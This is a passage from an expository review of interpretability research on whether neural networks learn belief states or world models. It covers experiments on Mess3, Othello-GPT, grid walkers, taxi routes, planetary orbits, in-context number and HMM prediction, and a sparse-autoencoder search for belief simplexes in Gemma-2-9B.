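They argue that networks trained on these processes do learn a kind of world model, but in some cases one that does not behave like any classical or quantum reality. If they are right, a network can model what produces its data without representing possible situations and assigning each a probability, as a belief would.

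### What separate beliefs leave out

The third difference arises when a source has several hidden parts. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes at once. Their transformers used about ten dimensions, while a joint belief about all five processes would need 242. Whether the smaller representation loses information depends on how the tokens carry information about the parts.

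If the parts run independently and each token reveals one output from each part, multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint belief exactly, because each output is evidence about its own part only. The same holds in some cases where the parts influence each other. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of the earlier ones. The token still determined every output, so an observer could update each belief separately, and the transformer again used about ten dimensions.

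Noise breaks this arrangement. For example, suppose two hidden parts are each equally likely to be up or down. A token names both states, but half the time a random one of the four possible tokens replaces it. An observer sees the token "up, up".

| State of the two parts | Exact joint belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| up, down | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
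| down, up | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| down, down | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Each part is up with probability 0.75 in both columns, so each separate belief is correct on its own. But their product gives only half the correct probability that the token is wrong about both parts. Suppose the observer then learns that the first part is down. The token must have been random, so it gives no information about the second part, and the probability that the second part is up should fall to 0.5. An observer with only separate beliefs would leave it at 0.75.

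In the noise experiments described earlier, Shai and colleagues replaced up to half of all tokens. After the early collapse to about ten dimensions, the activations changed little with up to 5% noise but spread into more dimensions with 10% or more. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final distribution of the activations was closer to separate beliefs than to a joint belief.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts. Alternatively, beliefs about single parts may account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, so training finds them first and the correlations later. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in these experiments, but both imply that a network's states can leave out real correlations for a long period of training.

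The number of dimensions is also an imperfect measure, because it includes only those needed to cover 95% of the variation in the activations. The steering experiments on Mess3 showed that the remaining few percent can contain decodable information. The early prediction error is better evidence that the networks were missing something, since they later reduced that error by using more dimensions.

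### Does factoring make a network easier to read?

Shai and colleagues regard their result as good news for interpretability. If a network stores each part of its world in its own small subspace, researchers can study the parts one at a time and then trace how information moves between them. Shai and colleagues expect the pressure to separate parts to be extreme in large models. With 20 three-state parts, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs about 3.5 billion, more than any existing residual stream has.

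Their measurements support the view that the subspaces are real features of the network. For each of the five processes, they varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. After training, the dimensions they found for the five processes added up to 14, while the five sets of activations together spanned 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been completely separate, so the subspaces overlapped only a little, whereas in the untrained network they overlapped heavily.

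The separation begins in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Each token is an arbitrary number between 0 and 431, yet the trained embeddings varied in only about 12 dimensions. Twelve is the number expected if the network had split each token into its five outputs, because three of the outputs have three possible values each and need two dimensions apiece, while the other two have four possible values each and need three dimensions apiece.

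Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions closely matched the transformer, but one with 64 spread its activations over about 16 dimensions. LSTMs spread theirs more widely even with 32 dimensions. A researcher could still recover all five processes from each of these networks, but would be less sure that each process has its own subspace.

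Factoring can mislead someone reading the network's state, as well as making predictions worse. Someone who reads one subspace at a time from a network that has dropped correlations gets a plausible probability for each part but no sign that the parts are related. In the example with noise, each reading is right at first, but after the first part turns out to be down, the reading for the second part is wrong. The error comes from how the network stores its information, not from a failure of the probe.

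Separate subspaces also need not correspond to human concepts. Two of the five processes in the experiment were versions of the Bloch Walk, so two of the parts into which the network divided its world had no finite list of hidden states. The researchers could recognise all five because they had built them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding such subspaces without knowing the parts in advance will require new tools. Factoring would make that search much easier, since a person would interpret many small spaces instead of one enormous one, but each one would still need an interpretation.

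### Capacity and the training target

A network may also fail to hold full beliefs because its task does not require them. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict future reward instead of the next token. The tasks came from experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink never arrives on 10% of trials. The longer the animal waits, the more likely it is to be in one of these trials, so a good prediction depends on the type of trial, which the animal cannot observe.

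The ideal belief in this task covers 25 hidden states, which record how much time has passed and whether a drink is still due. The network only has to output one number, the expected future reward. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with two units could learn to predict this number accurately, but their states encoded the belief poorly. Only networks with enough units had states that came to resemble the belief fully. With 50 units, a linear probe recovered the belief with an R² of 0.61 in the version where the drink always arrived and 0.67 in the other version, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 before training.

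Larger networks therefore contained more information about the belief than the task required. Some of this came from size alone, because probes also recovered more from larger untrained networks. How activity changed over time was a better sign of learning. An ideal observer takes up to 14 time steps to return to expecting nothing after an odour, but only 10 after a drink. Activity in the trained networks also took longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, whatever the network's size. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, even when a probe could recover much of the belief from them.

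## Experiments with games and simulated worlds

The hidden states of Mess3 have no meaning beyond the tokens they make more likely. But a person can describe the true state of a board game or a city, such as which squares hold black discs or which intersection a taxi has reached, so researchers can test whether a network represents that state in the same terms.

In most of these worlds, the tokens so far determine the state. An observer who knows the rules of Othello and has seen every move always knows the board position, so their belief state is always at a corner of the simplex. The experiments can show whether a network represents the state in human terms, but they reveal little about how it represents uncertainty.

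Researchers often conclude that a network does or does not have a "world model". In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), the phrase meant a network trained to predict an agent's environment. A smaller network then used this model to choose actions. Later definitions vary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires an internal belief over possible states and a way to update it, which is close to the technical notion of a belief state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) requires the network's computation to pass through a representation of the process behind the data, and adds conditions to exclude representations that follow trivially from the data or the task. To interpret a claim that a network has a world model, a reader therefore needs to know which test the network passed.

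### Othello and a wrong first guess

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so the training data did not include the board, the disc colours or the rules.

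After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another network was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes always had an error of at least 20%, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

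The difficulty came from how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On the same network, a linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black and white reached 75%.

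The gap arises because a linear probe cannot multiply stored values. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1, so the probe cannot recover the colour even if the network stores both *m* and *t* perfectly.

Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" suits Othello because the rules treat the two colours alike. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent, so a network that uses these labels can apply the same rule on every turn. The researchers' first guess at the variable was wrong, but the right one was just as easy for a person to understand.

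The high accuracy is not a by-product of the input either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" with a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, which requires only a record of who played where. The probe recovered 92% of what this baseline left unexplained.

To test whether the network uses this information, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 2.7 errors per board without an intervention, 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already shown, with a more complicated intervention, that the network could predict legal moves even for boards that no legal game can produce.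 As in the Mess3 experiments, these tests cover only the next move, and do not show whether the network would keep using the altered board when predicting later moves.

Nanda and colleagues found another linear code in the network, for which discs the latest move had flipped, and intervening on it also changed the predicted moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. This became more common as the board filled up, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still had the expected effect in these late positions, so the network may use both the board representation and simpler rules at once.

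The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues more narrowly that the network acquired one representation during training and uses it to predict. The interventions do not show that it could build a new representation for an unfamiliar game.

### Position, time and the next step

Othello has too many positions to compare a network with an ideal predictor on all of them. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports experiments in a world small enough for that comparison. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In one version it must return to the start, in another it must finish at one of two points four squares away, and in a third it must return to the start while avoiding obstacles. The network receives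 only the first few moves.

In every version, the walker's position and the number of steps taken contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Suppose the walker must return to the start, there are no obstacles, and it is two squares to the right of the start after two steps. An ideal predictor gives a step to the left a probability of 0.31 and a step to the right 0.20. If the walker is in the same place after six steps, these probabilities become 0.33 and 0.18, because less time remains to get back.

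The trained transformers predicted as well as possible. Just after the first attention layer, three quantities explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in their activations: the horizontal and vertical positions, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. The positions were divided because the attention head gave every earlier move almost equal weight, so it produced the average of the moves rather than their sum. Recovering the position itself requires multiplying that average by the number of steps, which a linear probe cannot do. The network's coordinates are therefore close to the ones a person would choose, but not identical.

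These coordinates were nearly the same across versions of the task. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall size, most pairs of versions scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Single-layer networks trained with obstacles scored lower, but still at least 0.72. The later layers then turned the shared coordinates into next-step odds for each task, and the similarity between the obstacle-free return task and the single-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

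The obstacles also allow a test that was not possible with Mess3. They block movement to the left and right at the endpoint and at the points two squares to either side of it. At all three points the next step must be up or down, with equal probability, but the later moves differ. The activations after attention still distinguished the three points, so they contained more than the next-step probabilities. This is probably because averaging the moves yields the position without extra computation, whether or not the next prediction requires it.

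Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same tasks predicted equally well. Recurrent networks cannot look back at earlier moves, so their states also had to distinguish these points, and linear probes recovered the coordinates from those states. But the coordinates explained only part of the variation in the states, and no separate stage held the coordinates alone. Both designs had to track the walker to predict well, but only the transformer did so in a form that a researcher could easily recognise.

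### Shuffling objects in groups

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a task that a person would naturally do one step at a time. A network reads up to 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects and must give the order of the objects after each one. The training data included the correct orders, so training directly encouraged the networks to track the state.

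Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two and swap the last two. A person would go through BAC, BCA and CBA to reach CAB. But each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, so making that move twice also turns ABC into CAB, without passing through BAC or CBA.

Many of the trained transformers appear to work in this way. Each layer combines neighbouring groups of instructions from the layer below into groups twice as long, so seven doublings are enough to cover 100 instructions. An activation in the middle layers may therefore encode a rearrangement, such as "move the first object to the end", rather than the order of the objects at any moment.

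Two kinds of evidence support this account. Linear probes could recover the final order for much longer sequences at each deeper layer, and interventions showed that increasingly long stretches of earlier positions stopped affecting the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any network updated the order step by step, but they caution that their tests cannot establish the exact mechanism.

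Other networks first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined groups to find the right one among the rest. These networks generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Which method a network learned depended on its design and initial weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. A linear probe for "even or odd" succeeded in the middle layers of the networks that used the shortcut and failed there in the others. Two networks that succeed at the same task can therefore have different intermediate states.

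In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests working with the methods transformers naturally use instead of making them reason sequentially, as a person would. That might improve their performance, but it would not make their intermediate states more familiar to a human reader.

### Legal turns on a strange map

The networks described so far tracked their worlds accurately, though some represented them in unexpected ways. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a network can also predict well when its model of the world is incoherent. Their example is a game like Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until a grid 1,000 rows high is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability ignores the board, yet its moves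 are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

For a realistic case, they created the Manhattan taxi data that Teoh and colleagues later used. The map has 4,580 intersections, and each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each network's top-ranked move was almost always legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of examples.

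Their main tests resemble the definition of a causal state. The "compression" test compares continuations after two routes to the same situation, as Teoh and colleagues did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. If two routes lead to different situations, a network should recognise the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The random-walk network recognised nearly all of these, but the other two recognised fewer than a quarter.

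Vafa, Chen and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the street map from the random-walk network's own routes. The resulting map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes could not explain the result. They also tested detours by replacing 10% of the moves with the legal move the network ranked lowest. The network trained on shortest routes then produced a valid route only 6% of the time, down from 99% without detours.

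Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also change the location encoded in the network by subtracting the vector for the true location and adding the vector for another. In 93% of test cases the network then chose the right move for the new location, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. Removing this information left its moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

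Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the network losing track of the taxi's location. Most of the variation among more than 4,500 intersection vectors lies in 244 dimensions, so many of the vectors overlap. When a taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then output a move that is legal only at the wrong intersection. Positions that late in a ride and that far from the destination made up 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of positions in the rides used to draw the map.

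This account also changes the interpretation of the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had correctly identified the shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. It lost the location later, as the taxi followed the continuation. Adding the correct location vector after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. This shows that the rest of the network can use the map, although the researchers had to supply the lost location and the compression score was still well below 1.

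The defence does not extend to networks trained on shortest routes. The table gives Beckmann and colleagues' results for all three.

| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection recovered by a probe | Rides completed with frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
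| Random walks | 0.52 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The second column of percentages covers intersections that the researchers held out when fitting the probe. The networks in the first two rows almost always made legal moves in ordinary use, but they had learned only a poor map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them. Random data exposes a network to situations that purposeful players and drivers avoid, where a rule of thumb is less likely to work. Human writing is also purposeful, so a language model's fluency on ordinary text is weak evidence that it has a complete picture of what the text describes.

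### Kepler, Newton or neither

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network carries over to a new task. They trained existing networks a little further on tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then checked whether the networks generalised based on that state.

Researchers further trained Othello networks to output the board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The networks seemed to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when those boards would lead to different games. This is consistent with the near-perfect linear probe on Othello-GPT, because the two studies used different networks and further training shows only which information a network uses most readily. The taxi network also had similar vectors for intersections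 with the same legal moves, but it still distinguished almost all of them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the orbits in a different solar system. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on one mass, *m*₁, and not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

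*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this imperfectly, as a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network without accurate distances can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

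Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They used a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed mass. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Positions visible | Fit (R²) of a linear probe for the force | Fit (R²) of a linear probe for the shape of the orbit |
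|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, there is little choice. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The remaining term is the pull of the sun, so an accurate prediction requires something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. This method predicted more accurately because an estimate based on many positions is less affected by noise.

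A researcher who probed only for forces would conclude that the network with the longer context had failed, just as Othello-GPT's representation looked obscure to researchers who probed for black and white. But an ellipse correctly describes an orbit, and people understood this before they understood gravity. This defence does not apply to the original network of Vafa, Chang and colleagues, which lacked even an accurate map of space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues relied on probes without interventions, so they did not establish that their networks use the ellipse or the force to make predictions. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. In the case of planets, both candidates were already known from the history of physics.

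## Studies of pretrained language models and natural text

Researchers find belief states in a network trained on Mess3 by computing the correct belief for every string and fitting a probe to those beliefs. They cannot do this for English because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it.

The theory covers English, since an HMM with infinitely many states can describe any process. Shai and colleagues give the example of strings of correctly matched brackets, where the hidden states form an endless chain that can be read as a count of the brackets still open. A list of hidden states for English would have to cover everything that affects what a writer writes next, and without that list, researchers have no target for training a probe.

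Researchers have therefore looked for settings where they know at least part of the process, or for signs of belief that they can detect without knowing it. Most of the models they studied have at most nine billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

### Estimating a mean from numbers in the prompt

When a researcher makes up a list of numbers, a language model has to infer their average from the prompt, because training on web text cannot have taught it the answer. This ability is known as in-context learning. If the researcher chose the distribution the numbers were drawn from, they can compare the model's answer with the right one.

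In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, long lists of random whole numbers separated by commas. They drew the numbers from normal distributions with means from 300 to 700 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. The model has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities after a comma form a complete forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matched the distribution the numbers came from.

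The activations also traced a smooth curve as the mean rose with the spread fixed at 100, and another curve, at right angles to the first, as the spread rose with the mean fixed at 500. Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations by adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the spread. The model therefore does not seem to store the mean and spread independently, in contrast to the factored representations of separate processes described earlier.

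A set of probes, one for each of nine means, identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. Each probe was useful only near the means it was fitted to. A probe fitted to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate at telling 350 from 400, and less accurate still for higher pairs. This suggests that the activations do not lie on a straight line, since one direction would then separate every pair.

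The curve also matters for interventions. A common way to steer a model from one state to another is to add part of the difference between their average activations, which moves the activations along a straight line. When Sarfati and colleagues steered the last layer this way from a mean of 300 towards 700, the forecast was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. The spread stayed close to 100 when they followed the curve instead.

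The forecasts themselves do not require a curve. Suppose the last layer recorded the exact log-probabilities of a normal distribution in linear form. Halfway along the straight line, the log-probability of a number *x* would be the average of its values at the two ends. Leaving out terms that do not depend on *x*, this is

½ × [−(*x* − 300)² / (2 × 100²)] + ½ × [−(*x* − 700)² / (2 × 100²)] = −(*x* − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

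Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes the final −2 and leaves a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The extra width must therefore come from differences between the real network and this ideal. For example, the network's forecasts may not be exactly normal far from the mean, and a normalisation step comes between the last layer and the output. As with the change of coordinates for an HMM, a network can store the same forecast in different shapes.

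Sarfati and colleagues call these states beliefs about the mean and spread. A person who believes that the mean is 500 also has some degree of confidence in that estimate. An ideal observer's estimate of the mean is typically off by about 10 after 100 numbers with a spread of 100, and by about 3 after 1,000 numbers. But the observer's forecasts for the next number are almost identical in the two cases, with standard deviations of about 100.5 and 100.05. The experiment varied the mean and the spread but did not separately vary how confident an observer should be about them. It is good evidence that the model represents estimates of two quantities that people understand, but it does not show whether the model represents its confidence in those estimates.

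The model might predict without estimating a mean. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted lists of numbers roughly as kernel density estimation would. This method places a small hump of probability around each number seen so far and adds up the humps. It doesn't use a mean, although one can be calculated from the result.

In a further test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon followed, while its predicted spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. After 300 of the new numbers, an observer who assumed that every number came from the same normal distribution would still predict a mean of about 392, with a spread of about 196.

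The model is clearly not this observer, but it may resemble one who expects occasional changes. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches. Which belief is correct after a switch depends on what an observer should assume about the process, and a researcher has to decide this because the numbers in the prompt do not determine it.

### Data from hidden Markov models in the prompt

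Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prompted models with sequences generated by HMMs, so the hidden states were known and the exact belief states could be computed. They tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families on 75 HMMs. Each HMM had four hidden states and a vocabulary of two, four or eight tokens. The HMMs also differed in how randomly they moved between states and in how much each token revealed about the hidden state.

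As the prompts grew to 4,096 tokens, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the HMM's matrices. The models had to learn the process from the prompt, so Dai and colleagues also compared them with methods that do the same.

| Method | What it learns from the prompt | What it uses to predict the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | The matrices of an HMM, by repeated adjustment | Probabilities of hidden states |
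| Spectral | One matrix per token, from counts of single tokens, pairs and triples | A vector updated after each token, whose entries need not be probabilities |
| Linear window | How much each recent token should raise or lower each possible next token | The sum of these separate effects |
| Non-linear window | What tends to follow each exact string of recent tokens | The latest string |

With three possible tokens and a window of eight, the linear window method has 24 inputs, while the non-linear one has to distinguish 6,561 strings.

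No method matched the language models on every HMM and at every length. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, because it predicts well even from short prompts, whereas the language models improve gradually. Baum–Welch is also the only one of these methods that assigns a probability to each of a set of hidden states, so the method closest to representing beliefs about hidden states fits the models' behaviour worst.

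Dai and colleagues trained small transformers on a single HMM with three hidden states, so that the models did not have to infer its matrices from the prompt. One layer with one attention head was enough. Most of the attention went to a few recent tokens, and a linear probe could read those tokens from the activations after the attention step. The step from these activations to the output was almost identical to the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Widening the predictor's window beyond about six tokens barely changed the match.

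This transformer predicted from a window of recent tokens rather than carrying a belief forward and updating it. The result is compatible with the additive formula that Piotrowski and colleagues found in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3, in which tokens gradually count for less as they get older. Someone who knew the HMM could still compute an approximate belief from the window, so a successful probe cannot distinguish a model that updates a belief from one that uses only recent tokens.

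Dai and colleagues then probed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B as it processed HMM data. For an HMM with three hidden states, the probe recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards, using 243 of the activations' 2,048 dimensions. Its estimates formed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues had found in small transformers. The experiments with untrained networks showed that accurate decoding at such an early layer may reflect little more than a record of recent tokens.

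They therefore ran interventions on two HMMs. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, so a good prediction combines evidence from a long stretch of text. In the second, the latest token is nearly enough to identify the state. They ran the model on one sequence and replaced its activation at the last position with the activation from another sequence. In two smaller interventions, they replaced only the main directions of variation, or made the smallest change that shifted the probe's output to the belief for the other sequence.

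All three interventions shifted the prediction as intended at later layers. On the HMM with noisy tokens, none of them did so in the first three layers, even though the belief could be decoded accurately there. Later layers can bypass even a fully replaced activation by attending to the original tokens. The belief was also easy to decode in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, but replacing the entire activation had no useful effect at any layer tested.

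A probe could also read the prediction one would make from the latest token alone in Qwen3-1.7B's activations on both HMMs. Again, changing this prediction altered the output on the HMM where the latest token nearly reveals the state, but had almost no effect on the other.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models do not perform optimal step-by-step inference and instead use something like a learned window, even where a longer memory would help. The small transformer is strong evidence that training can produce such a predictor. The evidence from the pretrained models is less direct. To intervene on the window method's "belief", the researchers used its next-token scores, not its record of recent tokens. Changing these scores should change the output whatever method produced them, as in the steering experiments on Mess3.

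Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found another case of readable information that had little effect. They gave language models up to eight examples of words labelled positive or negative, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal observer should be about the next label. One direction in the models' last layer tracked this uncertainty. Removing the direction from Pythia-410M destroyed the pattern without a matching loss in how well the model's answers followed the evidence. Even if the model had depended on it, the direction would show only how uncertain the model was, not which possibilities it was uncertain between.

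### Searching for simplexes without a known process

The prompt studies show how a model handles an artificial process, but not which hidden states it has learned to track in ordinary text. If a language model tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, the relevant part of its activations might fill a triangle, as it does for Mess3. Researchers can therefore look for such states by searching for triangles, without knowing what the states represent.

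Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. Levinson's had 16,384 latents, about 68 of them active for a typical token. Levinson grouped latents that write to similar parts of the residual stream, then fitted simplexes with different numbers of corners to each group's activity on web text. Thirteen groups, of four to 26 latents each, looked promising. Eleven fit a triangle and two fit a tetrahedron.

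Levinson had first tried the search on a small transformer trained on five processes at once, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. The search found a separate group of latents for each process, but the R² for predicting the correct states ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 across groups. The states of a Bloch Walk process fill a disc, which has no corners, so a search of this kind can find a group of latents that belong together and still describe it with corners that the process does not have.

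Simplexes also arise for reasons unrelated to belief. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that the representations of three languages in a language model form a triangle and those of four form a tetrahedron. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier findings that networks trained to sort inputs into categories place the categories at the corners of a simplex. In both cases, the corners are categories, and the findings do not show whether a point between them is a degree of belief.

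Levinson's main concern was a related problem, the tiling artefact. Suppose three latents divide up, or tile, the range of text types, with one responding to instructions, another to advertising and a third to page metadata. A program that fits simplexes will place one latent at each corner of a triangle, even if the model never represents uncertainty about which kind of text it is reading.

To detect this, Levinson tested how well each group predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities. A point in a triangle has three mixture weights, which measure how much each corner contributes to it. If the weights represent a real mixture, they should predict the probabilities better than any single latent does. Levinson compared them for 50 tokens in each group, once using text whose points lay near the corners and once using text whose points lay in the interior. Five of the 13 groups passed at least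 one of the two tests.

| Suggested meaning of the corners | Tokens predicted better by the mixture, near corners | Tokens predicted better by the mixture, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Simple, formal, complex syntax | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| Simple, formal third-person, instructional text | 0% | 84% | not tested |
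| Function words, content nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Third, first, second person | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |

Passing this test does not fully rule out tiling, because the test compares several mixture weights with a single latent. Suppose three kinds of text are equally common, each activates its own latent to the same degree, and some token's log-probability is −2 in the first kind, −4 in the second and −6 in the third. The best single latent can only separate one kind from the other two, which explains 75% of the variation in log-probability. The mixture weights separate all three kinds and explain all of the variation, even though every text belongs wholly to one kind. Comparing the weights with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

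Levinson also ran the search on random groups of latents as controls, and three of these looked enough like simplexes to test. None of the three passed the interior test, according to the paper's text and listed results, although the caption above those results states that one did. In all three, the mixture weights did not do better for any of the 50 tokens in the interior.

Levinson calls this contrast, five passes against none, the central result, but it is fairly weak because there were only three controls. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the 16 groups, all five would have been in real groups about 29% of the time. The very small *p*-values that Levinson reports, some below 10⁻¹⁴, measure how consistently the mixture won across the 50 tokens within one group, not whether real groups pass more often than random ones.

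### How the corners got their names

The designers of Mess3 know what each corner means, but Levinson had to interpret the corners of the triangles in Gemma. He had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, propose a description of the text near each corner. Claude did this 20 times for each group, and Levinson combined the results. A third model, Qwen-2.5-72B, then tried to match new pieces of text to the descriptions. A group qualified for steering if at least two of its corners scored 0.15 or more, which is a lenient threshold.

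Four of the five groups that passed the prediction test have no steering score because they did not qualify for the steering test. The group with the most consistent advantage over single latents received the lowest rating for label clarity. Only one of the 13 groups received the highest rating, with corners for instructional text, promotional text and metadata, and it failed both versions of the prediction test. The method therefore found no usable description for most of the groups with the best evidence of a predictive mixture.

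Levinson offers two explanations for the strongest group. Its mixture may represent something real that affects the model's predictions but is hard to recognise from short pieces of text. Alternatively, the group's 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions that happen to predict well together. Under the first explanation, the group would represent a state that helps prediction without corresponding to a concept people recognise, but the evidence does not yet show which explanation is right.

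For the groups that qualified, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner, let the model continue writing and had Qwen judge whether the new text fitted that corner's description. The controls scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Of the real groups, only the one labelled by grammatical person scored higher than the best control, with 0.42. It is the only candidate that both the prediction test and this steering test support.

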